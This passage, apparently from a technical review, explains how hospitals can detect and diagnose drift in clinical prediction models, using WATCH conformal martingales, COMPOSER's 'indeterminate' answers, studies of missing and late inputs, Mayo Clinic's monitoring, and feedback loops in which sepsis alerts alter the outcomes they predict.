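The betting strategy divides the wealth among the three values of e under five rules, some of which keep the wealth on whichever bet has been winning. One rule always spreads its fifth of the starting wealth evenly, so its gains and losses cancel. The total can never fall below 0.2, so even after years without a change it needs to grow at most 500-fold to reach 100.

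In the lactate example, using a constant e of −0.5 amounts to splitting the wealth evenly between e = −1 and e = 0. The wealth would then typically grow from 1 to 100 within about 350 patients after the real concept change, but within only about 80 after the harmless virtual drift.

The method can't detect some changes. With independent p-values, the bets have an expected profit only if the average p-value differs from 0.5, so the method would miss a balanced increase in very small and very large values. Some changes also don't affect the score. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% scores 0.5 whatever the outcome, so the true risk of such patients could climb to 90% without affecting the p-values.

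Prinster and colleagues also offer a faster version, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the growth in wealth since every possible starting point and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. Its weaker guarantee is that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c outcomes. With c = 20,000, that is at least 1,000 days in a ward that records 20 outcomes a day.

### Weights that absorb virtual drift

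WATCH adjusts for a new patient mix by applying importance weights to the calibration patients so that their input mix matches the new one. After the move to an even lactate mix, the weighted calibration shares match the virtual-drift column of the table, the p-values become uniform again, and the wealth stops growing. After the pure real concept change, all the weights remain 1, so the wealth grows as before.

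In practice, a classifier estimates the weights. The main monitor starts to apply them once the wealth of a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, passes a set level. This second martingale scores each new record by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the earlier data.

The two monitors together help diagnose the type of shift. If only the input monitor reacts, the weights have adjusted for a mild virtual drift. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, that points to real concept change. If both react, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too extreme to adjust for.

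WATCH needs an extra rule to raise an alarm for an extreme shift. A new patient who resembles nobody in the calibration set gets a very large weight, so the p-value depends mostly on the random tie-breaker u and looks uniform. Prinster and colleagues therefore set u to 0 whenever the new patient's share of the total weight reaches the error rate allowed for the model's prediction sets, such as 10%. This lowers the p-values and makes the wealth grow. The resulting alarm may mean only that the hospital has too few comparable patients. The 1/c limit does not cover this alarm because the rule makes the p-values non-uniform by design.

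Mixed drift is harder to diagnose because the main monitor tests two assumptions at once, that P(Y|X) has not changed and that the weights are right. If an epidemic brought in new kinds of patients and also changed their risks, both monitors could react, and WATCH would then diagnose an extreme input shift. Oda's monitor would report "real" if it detected the change in risk.

### Three sepsis scenarios

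Prinster and colleagues illustrate the diagnosis with simulated data, which they interpret as predicting sepsis from age alone. In the first scenario, the hospital starts to see younger patients. Young adults are well represented in the training data, and their risk is lower and less variable. The input monitor reacts, the weights adjust and the main monitor raises no alarm.

In the second scenario, patients are much older than most of those in the training data, and both monitors react. This shift is close to expansionary virtual drift, so an alarm is reasonable even if the risk at each age has not changed.

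In the third scenario, a new microbial strain is especially severe in children. The patients' ages stay the same, so only the main monitor reacts and the diagnosis is real concept change. An actual strain like this would probably also put more children in hospital. The input monitor might then react too, and the same rise in risk would get the diagnosis from the second scenario. The hospital would retrain the model either way, but it might wrongly keep old cases that no longer reflect children's risk.

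### Experiments on real data

The main experiments used three public datasets: a US medical expenditure survey, bicycle hire records, and measurements of superconducting materials. To create a harmless shift in the medical survey, the researchers made younger, better-educated people more common after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals then contained the true value more often than before, yet an unweighted martingale raised needless alarms. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept their coverage near 90% and avoided the alarms. The results, averaged over 200 runs, were similar for the other two datasets.

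The researchers created harmful shifts by altering the recorded outcomes according to selected inputs, which simulates a real concept change. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, directly tests whether prediction sets miss the true outcome too often. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm, with each method set to a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Dataset | WATCH | Unweighted martingale | Test of missed outcomes |
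|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductivity | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH detected shifts three to five times as fast as the test of missed outcomes, but no faster than the unweighted martingale, so the benefit of weighting is that it avoids needless alarms. With the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, WATCH had a smaller advantage over a comparable version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. It needed 102 cases rather than 111 on medical expenditure, and the two were level on bicycle hire. WATCH took under a second to compute, while the other method took more than a minute.

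On the medical survey, the pair of monitors also distinguished between mild input shift, extreme input shift and real concept change. The evidence is a plot of average wealth over 200 runs, which does not show how often a single run would give the right diagnosis.

The trade-off is clearer in tests on small photographs. When the images were mildly corrupted, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the unweighted martingale, but it missed slightly more changes (6.6 compared with 5.9). The researchers had mixed some corrupted test images into the calibration data to improve the weights. A hospital could not do this for a shift that hasn't happened yet, so the weights would probably help less at first.

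### What the guarantee requires

Earlier versions of the paper stated that the weighted p-values are independent for any kind of data, as long as the weights are exact. This was wrong, and the current version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that once the unordered collection of past observations is known, their order gives no further information about the next one.

The correction includes a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are coin flips. If they differ, the third always repeats the second; if they match, the third is another coin flip. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. In that case, betting on a small third p-value has an expected profit of 8.3% even though nothing has changed, so the 1/c limit fails.

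Prinster and colleagues note that their experiments are unaffected, because independent observations always satisfy the condition. Hourly hospital data generally would not satisfy it. For example, a lactate level rising from 2 to 4 suggests a different next reading than one falling from 4 to 2, even though both sequences contain the same two values. Using one window per patient would remove this dependence within a stay.

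The guarantee has another gap because WATCH stops updating its calibration set once weighting begins. All later p-values depend on the same calibration patients, so they are not independent. The guarantee strictly requires either a fresh calibration set for every new patient or one so large that it matches the true distribution of scores. Suppose a hospital has 100 calibration patients and, by chance, the average p-value is off by one standard error, or about 0.03. A well-chosen bet would then typically reach a wealth of 100 after about 900 patients, even without drift.

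Adding new patients to the calibration set creates the opposite problem. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that patients from after a change then enter the set and make later patients look less unusual, especially if the change comes early.

The limit on false alarms also assumes correct weights, but WATCH has to estimate them. In one simulation, logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, and WATCH raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm for the same shift when a neural network estimated the weights. Whether a shift is "too extreme" therefore depends partly on the classifier and on how long it has been collecting data, since at first it has few recent patients to learn from.

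Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, works out how much random error the weights add. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calibration cases only if the average squared weight is finite. For the lactate weights, this average is 1.56. If very large weights are common enough to make the average infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. For one such distribution, cutting the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many cases instead of 100.

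Pournaderi also shows that estimating the weights partly from the calibration patients' own inputs can give less random error than using the true weights. This result applies only to weight models of the right form, so it does not apply to the logistic regression in the simulation. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes fixing the weights in advance, then testing on incoming cases whether the reweighted old data match the new data closely enough. Combined with WATCH, this test could help a hospital tell bad weights from a change in risk.

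### WATCH against the two-axis monitor

Oda ran WATCH on the same artificial streams as the two-axis monitor, using a reimplementation based on the released code. WATCH raised an alarm within 34 to 51 samples of the drastic STAGGER rule changes and identified the covariate shifts within 55 to 103 samples. The two-axis monitor always took at least 500.

WATCH was much worse at detecting the smaller SEA changes. At the setting Oda had calibrated to avoid false alarms, it missed the change in three of five runs and took 821 and 5,506 samples to detect it in the other two. With only five runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

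Two of five new streams without drift also set off false alarms at every threshold Oda tried, up to 10,000. Oda attributes this to unstable weights. The test's alarm rule, CUSUM, also has a weaker guarantee than the 1/c limit. A threshold of 10,000 ensures only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 samples, and the streams contained 20,000, so some false alarms would be possible even with perfect weights.

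Oda cautions that these results do not come from the original software and that the benchmark gives no credit for adapting to mild shifts, which is WATCH's main purpose. WATCH is the better choice for a hospital most concerned about a sudden epidemic, and the slower monitor is better for one most concerned about a modest change in risk.

### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" answer

An earlier sepsis model, COMPOSER, deals with unfamiliar inputs one prediction at a time. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed it at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) and also tested it on patients from Emory University Hospital (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). Each hour, a neural network condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details into a short list of numbers. The model compares it with two stored sets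 of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If no more than 5% of the examples in each set are at least as atypical as the new record, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

These p-values use only inputs, so they can flag a patient outside the model's support without waiting for an outcome. Like any label-free check, they cannot detect a real concept change that leaves the input distribution the same.

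Across more than six million hourly predictions, about 20% of those for patients without sepsis were indeterminate, compared with 8% of those for patients with it. In a typical group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had all their predictions in the period before sepsis rejected as indeterminate. In Emory's intensive-care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. The indeterminate answers may not explain the whole reduction, because COMPOSER also processes the inputs differently. The reduction is hard to reconcile with the reported shares of correct alarms, 24.3% and 23.0%. If false alarms fell by 85% and the share of correct alarms barely changed, the number of correct alarms must have fallen by a similar proportion.

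Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest ordering further tests where data are missing, and using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate answers to decide when to update the model.

UCSD began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after that date. In the first five months of use, 9.5% of these patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical forecast based on the earlier period. The death rate before deployment was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised, and the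 fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two sites.

To detect drift, the hospital tracks the median of every input and checks the model's sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct every two weeks. A plan agreed in advance calls for retraining if performance falls below set limits. This had not happened by the time of the report.

Later figures also show no sharp decline. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, report that COMPOSER alone had a sensitivity of 72.9% in late 2023 and 70.8% in May and June 2024, while the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 25.1%. The 2024 group included only 139 patients with sepsis, too few to reveal a modest change, and neither measure tests calibration.

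The same team has since added a language model for cases where COMPOSER's score is uncertain, from 0.5 to 0.75. The model reads clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. In the 2024 patients, the combined system had the same sensitivity as COMPOSER alone, but a larger share of its alarms were correct (58.2%). The improvement came from information missing from the original inputs, which new weights or an "indeterminate" answer could not have supplied.

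## Missing inputs and late outcomes in four deployed hospital systems

COMPOSER can withhold a score when a patient's record is too unlike its training data, but many deployed models return a score whatever data they receive, even if half the laboratory results are late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unnamed deployed systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed their parameters, inputs or thresholds. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MR scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days.

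Kopanitsa compared each system's validation before release with its first six months of use ("early") and with the period after that ("mature"). The monthly measures included AUROC, calibration, the share of expected inputs missing when the model ran, and how late the data arrived. The calibration intercept and slope are a and b in the curve used earlier to explain the Vanderbilt detector, logit c(p) = a + b logit(p). A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

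| System | AUROC, validation | AUROC, early | AUROC, mature | Slope, validation | Slope, early | Slope, mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the mature phase, System A's intercept was −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope together, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to an observed rate of about 8%, and a predicted risk of 60% to about 48%.

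Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened before discrimination. The pattern is clearest in Systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01. System D fits less well because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in those months, while the 95% confidence interval for its slope still included 1. Slope and AUROC also have different scales, so a bigger fall in one does not prove that it worsened first.

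Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found a milder version of this pattern at two German hospitals. The AUROCs of their models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the shifts did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, so a change in coding may have contributed. Both conditions were also much rarer than kidney injury, which makes calibration curves noisier.

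### How strong the link with missing inputs is

To look for causes, Kopanitsa regressed the calibration slope on several indicators of change. A coefficient of −0.42 means that when the indicator was one standard deviation higher, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower. An asterisk marks a coefficient whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Indicator | System A | System B | System C | System D |
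|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Change in demographic mix | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |

Kopanitsa also pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time. The workflow indicators accounted for 21 to 28 percentage points of the variation in slope, and the population indicators for 5 to 7.

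These are associations, as Kopanitsa acknowledges. Missingness rose over the study while calibration worsened, so shared trends may explain the link, as with the clusters of years in the Boston records. The pooled model includes a term for time, which removes a linear trend but not a curved one. Kopanitsa also found that missingness and lateness in earlier periods were associated with later calibration, but shared trends can also produce that result.

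If each data point was a month, as in the main analysis, the regressions had at most 24 points per system. In a simple regression on 24 points, the 95% interval for a coefficient near zero would be wider than ±0.4, yet the intervals for demographic mix are about ±0.08. The paper does not explain why they are so narrow.

Missingness also partly reflects patient mix. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied 6,039 stays on general wards at a South Korean hospital. Lactate results were missing for 83.3% of patients who did not deteriorate and for 7.4% of those who did. By these counts, 17% of patients with a lactate result deteriorated, compared with 0.3% of those without one. The contrast is partly due to the wards studied, since nearly two-thirds of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where few patients deteriorated. Still, a hospital that began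 admitting healthier patients would have more missing lactate results, and Kopanitsa's regression would classify the increase as a workflow change. However, the inputs that went missing most in Systems A and B were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation, which suggests a workflow problem.

Even a firm link with workflow would not identify the type of drift. Kopanitsa sorts drift into population, workflow and temporal categories. Population drift covers demographic changes, which may be virtual drift, and changes in the outcome rate, which may come from label shift or real concept change. Workflow drift covers changes in the availability, timing or meaning of data, which can produce any of these types. Temporal drift is whatever the other two categories don't explain.

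### One laboratory feed, three types of drift

Suppose a model that uses lactate results runs on 1,000 patients. Doctors order the test for 500 of them, and 10% of the results are still pending when the model runs. The table shows the number of patients in each group and their risk of the outcome, at release and after each of three workflow changes.

| Situation | High lactate | Low lactate | Result pending | Test not ordered | Type of drift |
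|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 180, 40% | 270, 10% | 50, 22% | 500, 2% | – |
| Results arrive late | 100, 40% | 150, 10% | 250, 22% | 500, 2% | Virtual drift |
| Doctors test only sicker patients | 180, 40% | 90, 10% | 30, 30% | 700, 4.3% | Mixed drift |
| Laboratory phones wards about high results | 180, 30% | 270, 10% | 50, 18% | 500, 2% | Real concept change |

In the first change, the feed slows down and a random half of the results are pending. The pending group grows, but the risk in each group stays the same. In the second, doctors stop testing 200 patients who would have had low lactate and whose risk is 10%. These patients join the untested group and double its average risk. In the third, phone calls lead to earlier treatment, which lowers the risk for patients with high lactate without changing any input.

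The late results are virtual drift only because the record separates pending tests from tests that nobody ordered. If the model receives both as "missing", the risk implied by a missing result rises from 3.8% to 8.7%, and the drift is mixed. More generally, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* that a change in missingness is virtual drift if the record marks which values are missing and values go missing either at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded inputs. Merging the two groups breaks the second condition, because missingness then depends on a doctor's order that is not among the model's inputs.

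Some models receive no indicator that a value is missing. The one that Sim and colleagues tested replaces a missing result with the patient's last value or, if there is none, a normal one. This works reasonably well while doctors skip tests mainly for healthy patients, but in a feed outage the sickest patients could be assigned normal values too. When the researchers removed all laboratory and oxygen readings, the AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.896. They do not report calibration, which such an outage could worsen more than AUROC.

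In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) describe a change in what staff measure, and when, as both a covariate shift and a concept shift in the recorded data. For example, they found that patients with good outcomes in MIMIC-III had fewer kinds of test if they were admitted at a weekend.

A shortage of blood-culture bottles in 2024 produced a larger change. *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions* (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava et al., 2025) reports that Stanford Health Care warned doctors about the shortage and blocked most repeat cultures. Median weekly orders fell from 861 to 692, while the share that were positive rose from 7.1% to 8.4%. That is roughly 61 positive cultures a week before and 58 after, so an order had become stronger evidence of infection.

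Rationing blood cultures can also change the label. Two University of Pennsylvania hospitals limited doctors to one set of blood cultures per patient per day. Detected infections fell from 5.8 to 4.1 per 1,000 patient-days, calculated from the counts in Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues (2026), *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction*. The declines were statistically significant only for certain groups of bacteria. For a model that predicts bloodstream infection, a drop in detection is a real concept change even if just as many patients are infected.

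### Separating the data feed from the passage of time

Developers usually build models on a research database, which receives hospital records after staff have corrected and completed them. A live model has to use whatever the record contains when it makes a prediction. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this difference at the University of Michigan. The study's logistic regression predicted each day whether an inpatient would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. From July 2020 to June 2021 it ran silently on 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which involved the infection.

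The researchers later extracted the same stays from the research database and ran the model again. This gave them three results to compare:

| Period | Data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows compare different periods using the same data source, and the last two compare different sources for the same patients. The AUROC rose by 0.005 over time and fell by 0.016 because of the live feed, for a net loss of 0.011. Because there were so few infections, the 95% interval for the net loss was wide (−0.033 to 0.056), and there may have been no loss.

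The Brier score shows the opposite pattern, with most of its rise coming from the passage of time. However, giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007, so the model's outputs were far too high to serve as probabilities. Since more than 99% of patients had no infection, the rise mainly means that the model gave uninfected patients higher scores. A change in inputs could have raised those scores without any change in risk.

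Ötles and colleagues looked for the faults in the feed by replacing one group of live inputs at a time with the database version. Correcting the medication history helped most, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so the team switched to records of the drugs patients had received. The feed also failed on 10 of 356 days. Most patients whose live and database scores differed greatly had been in hospital during those failures.

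A drift detector that compared this live feed with the training data could have raised an alarm on the first day, before anything at the hospital had changed, so its reference window should come from the live feed. Kopanitsa did not re-extract the data in this way, so part of the early fall in calibration may reflect a difference between the validation data and the live inputs, though a fixed difference would not explain why calibration kept getting worse.

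### What Mayo Clinic's monitor checks

Control Tower is a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. It uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe two years of monitoring it. A member of the team opened a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes, and checked:

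- the number of predictions made each day, since zero suggests a broken connection;
- the distribution of predicted risks over the past two weeks, compared with the training data;
- the distribution of every input, alongside its importance to the model;
- the share of each input that was missing, going back to the model's release.

The checks revealed a gradual fall in recorded troponin tests because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data. Doctors were still ordering the tests. The Boston hospital's new record system had changed its item numbers in much the same way. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model. Faust and colleagues advise fixing such errors before considering retraining, because a model retrained on the faulty feed would learn a false meaning for the missing results.

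Most of the 14 problems in the team's sample log were technical, such as server restarts, expired certificates and slow databases. The team told clinicians to use their own judgment if scores were a day old, and to stop using the tool if an input was missing entirely.

The dashboard does not check outcomes, so it could not have detected a pure real concept change. The team had planned to check them, but other work kept it from building the separate data pipeline this required. Faust and colleagues describe the predicted risks as mostly consistent, with the average rising by 0.005% a day. If they mean percentage points, the average would rise by 3.7 points over two years, which could be substantial for a model that predicts a risk near zero for most patients. Without outcomes, the team could not tell whether patients' needs had risen as well.

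### How long outcomes take

The typical wait for labels in Kopanitsa's study was 1 to 3 days for transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed outpatient diagnosis. This wait adds to the time needed to collect enough patients, as in Oda's test of late labels. System C's calibration for January could remain incomplete until 28 March.

If the outcome is death within 14 days, the hospital can record a death on day 2 immediately but has to wait until day 14 to confirm that a patient survived. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die, spread evenly over the two weeks. After one week, five have died. A monitor that counted the other 95 as survivors would report a death rate of 5%, making the risk falsely appear to have halved. If it used only confirmed labels, it would report a death rate of 100%, because no survivals have been confirmed yet. It should wait until 14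 days have passed for every patient in the comparison.

In the Michigan study, a patient was labeled infected only after a positive test, which doctors ordered only when they suspected the infection. Diagnosis codes do not record when an illness began, so Cabanillas Silva and colleagues could not tell whether their models' alerts came before or after onset. Records can also change after discharge. Ötles and colleagues report that most updates to their research database occur within 30 days, so an outcome rate calculated earlier may need correcting.

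Because of these delays, Kopanitsa recommends using missingness and lateness as early warnings and outcomes as later confirmation. The responses Kopanitsa proposes before confirmation include correcting the workflow, suspending the model and recalibrating it. The first two make sense, but recalibration needs outcomes, because without them a hospital does not know whether to raise or lower the predicted risks.

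### Feed first, then inputs, then outcomes

Staff should first rule out a fault in the data feed, because it can look like any kind of drift and they can often find it within a day. They can check that the model is running, that results are recent, and that every laboratory code still maps to an input. Where possible, they should count pending tests separately from tests that nobody ordered. Re-extracting data for a sample of patients once their records have stopped changing, as the Michigan team did, can reveal subtler errors.

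If the feed is sound, the next step is to compare recent inputs with those from an earlier period of live data. The comparison should include how often doctors order each test and for which patients. A difference points to virtual or mixed drift, and a known event such as the bottle shortage may explain it.

The hospital should check outcomes last because they take longest to arrive. It should compare outcome rates between periods among patients with similar readings, similar predicted risks and the same missing inputs. Matching on missing inputs matters because, as *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, prediction errors can change among patients with the same missingness status even if the number of those patients does not. In the lactate example, the risk among untested patients stays at 2% when results are late, but rises to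 4.3% when doctors test only sicker patients. Detecting that rise requires about 900 untested patients from each period, by the standard sample-size formula for two proportions.

The hospital should start the third check without waiting for an alarm from the first two, because neither would detect a pure real concept change such as the one caused by the laboratory's phone calls.

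## Sepsis alerts that change the outcomes they predict

The laboratory's phone calls in the lactate example lowered patients' risk without changing any input, and a sepsis alert is meant to do the same. Clinicians treat the patients it flags, fewer of them deteriorate, and the model's predictions then look too high. Researchers call this kind of feedback performativity.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, which is correct if nobody acts on it. The hospital sends an alert for any risk above 30%, clinicians treat all 100 patients, and treatment prevents half the cases. Only 20 patients go into shock, so the model seems to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, it predicts a 20% risk. That is below the threshold, so the alerts and the extra treatment stop, and 40 of the next 100 patients go into shock.

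| Model | Predicted risk | Alerts | Events per 100 patients | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 | Twofold overestimate |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 | Twofold underestimate |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 | Twofold overestimate |

With a locked model, the number of events would have stayed at 20. Recalibration would cause the same harm as retraining because it uses the same outcomes. With a threshold of 15%, the retrained model would still trigger alerts and its 20% prediction would match the outcomes, but only while clinicians kept treating these patients.

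The treatment, like the unrecorded infection in the earlier lactate example, is not among the model's inputs, so the fall in observed risk from 40% to 20% counts as a real concept change. But the risk without treatment has not changed, and clinicians need to know that risk when they decide whether to treat.

A milder strain that halved untreated risk would also produce 20 events if the treatment had no effect, and retraining would then be correct. Outcomes from treated patients alone cannot distinguish the two situations, and Oda's two-axis monitor would classify both as "real".

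### How much a deployed alert changes care

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is one of the few sepsis models with published evidence on both clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

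They therefore confirmed about a third of all alerts. If only confirmed alerts led to extra treatment, and the treated third had the same risk before treatment as the rest, the observed risk in the worked example would fall from 40% to about 33%, not to 20%.

The main outcome study covered 590,736 monitored patients and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. According to Physician's Weekly, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. Those figures imply death rates of roughly 14.3% in the faster group and 17.6% in the slower group. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, a model that correctly predicted deaths in the slower group would overestimate them by about 23% in the faster group.

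The study's design cannot establish that TREWS improved patient outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial, but Patient Safety Learning's *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* describes a cohort study of the association between clinicians' responses and outcomes. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones rather than care with and without TREWS. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. Patients with unusual symptoms may get a slower response and be harder to treat. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only to the extent that the hospital recorded them.

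*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a cluster-randomised trial of a different system at one centre in Thailand. With machine-learning alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. A feedback loop that speeds up treatment for about eight patients in 100 would be hard to see in a calibration curve, though it could build up over repeated retraining.

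### Simulations of the loop

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* that the better a model and its associated treatment work, the faster the model appears to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how much worse a locked model can appear to perform when clinicians treat the patients it flags. They took a published model of patient deterioration and real outcomes, then simulated extra treatment for flagged patients. As the treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model and the patients' untreated risks were unchanged. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because, if treatment prevents every event that the model flags, the only events left are in patients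 with low scores.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They divided MIMIC-IV intensive-care admissions into ten equal periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the deaths the model correctly flagged, they changed the outcome to survival, as if clinicians had acted on the alert and saved the patient. They then retrained and recalibrated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

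One round of retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 even when only 5% of flagged deaths were prevented. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 at a threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

The drop at that lowest rate is surprisingly large, and the alerts' success may not explain most of it. Vaid and colleagues also simulated neglect, by changing 1% of the survivors the model had correctly cleared to deaths. They describe a prevention rate of zero as a model with no effect on care, so their baseline presumably leaves neglect out. If one patient in ten dies, then among 1,000 patients the alerts prevent four or five deaths and neglect adds about four. Because there are only about 100 deaths in all, the few added by neglect, which have low scores, reduce the AUROC far more than a few extra survivors with high scores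 do.

A second simulation, using data from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, showed that using one model can spoil the training data for another. The first model predicted acute kidney injury, which preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for a later mortality model. In the simulation, clinicians acted successfully on half of the first model's correct alerts, which changed 185 of those deaths to survivals. The mortality model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its AUPRC fell from 0.23 to 0.16. A hospital investigating drift in one model therefore needs to know which other models it is using.

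### Predictions that make themselves true

Feedback can also reinforce a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. A model retrained on such cases predicts an even lower chance of survival for the next patient.

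Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with 31,269 stays from an early version of MIMIC-IV, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, they recorded the patient as dead. The initial model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. If the clinician always trusted it, recorded deaths per 1,000 patients would rise from 100 to 280, which is why they call this a worst-case analysis.

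False positives rose with each update, but the AUROC of a logistic regression stayed stable because the ranking of patients barely changed. Updating on the latest year alone was among the worst strategies, although it had worked best after the Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008. The model deteriorated more slowly when it was refitted on all the data, including records from before deployment, and when clinicians were more sceptical of its alerts.

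Adam and colleagues suggest looking for a rise in sensitivity after deployment. If the model originally flagged 60 of the 100 true deaths, it would appear to flag 240 of 280, or 86%. A successful sepsis alert lowers measured sensitivity instead, because the flagged events it prevents never enter the records.

In one simulation, leaving flagged patients out of the update worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, leaving out the patients whose care had changed mostly restored the AUPRC but not the specificity. Neither method suits a hospital where untreated risk may really have changed, because both exclude the patients whose data are most informative about high risk.

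### Monitoring only untreated patients

The simplest way to keep treatment from distorting the outcomes is to monitor only patients who did not receive it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when this is valid. An overall error rate is unsuitable because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, and their mix changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes. The researchers instead monitor the outcome rate at each predicted risk, which requires one of two assumptions.

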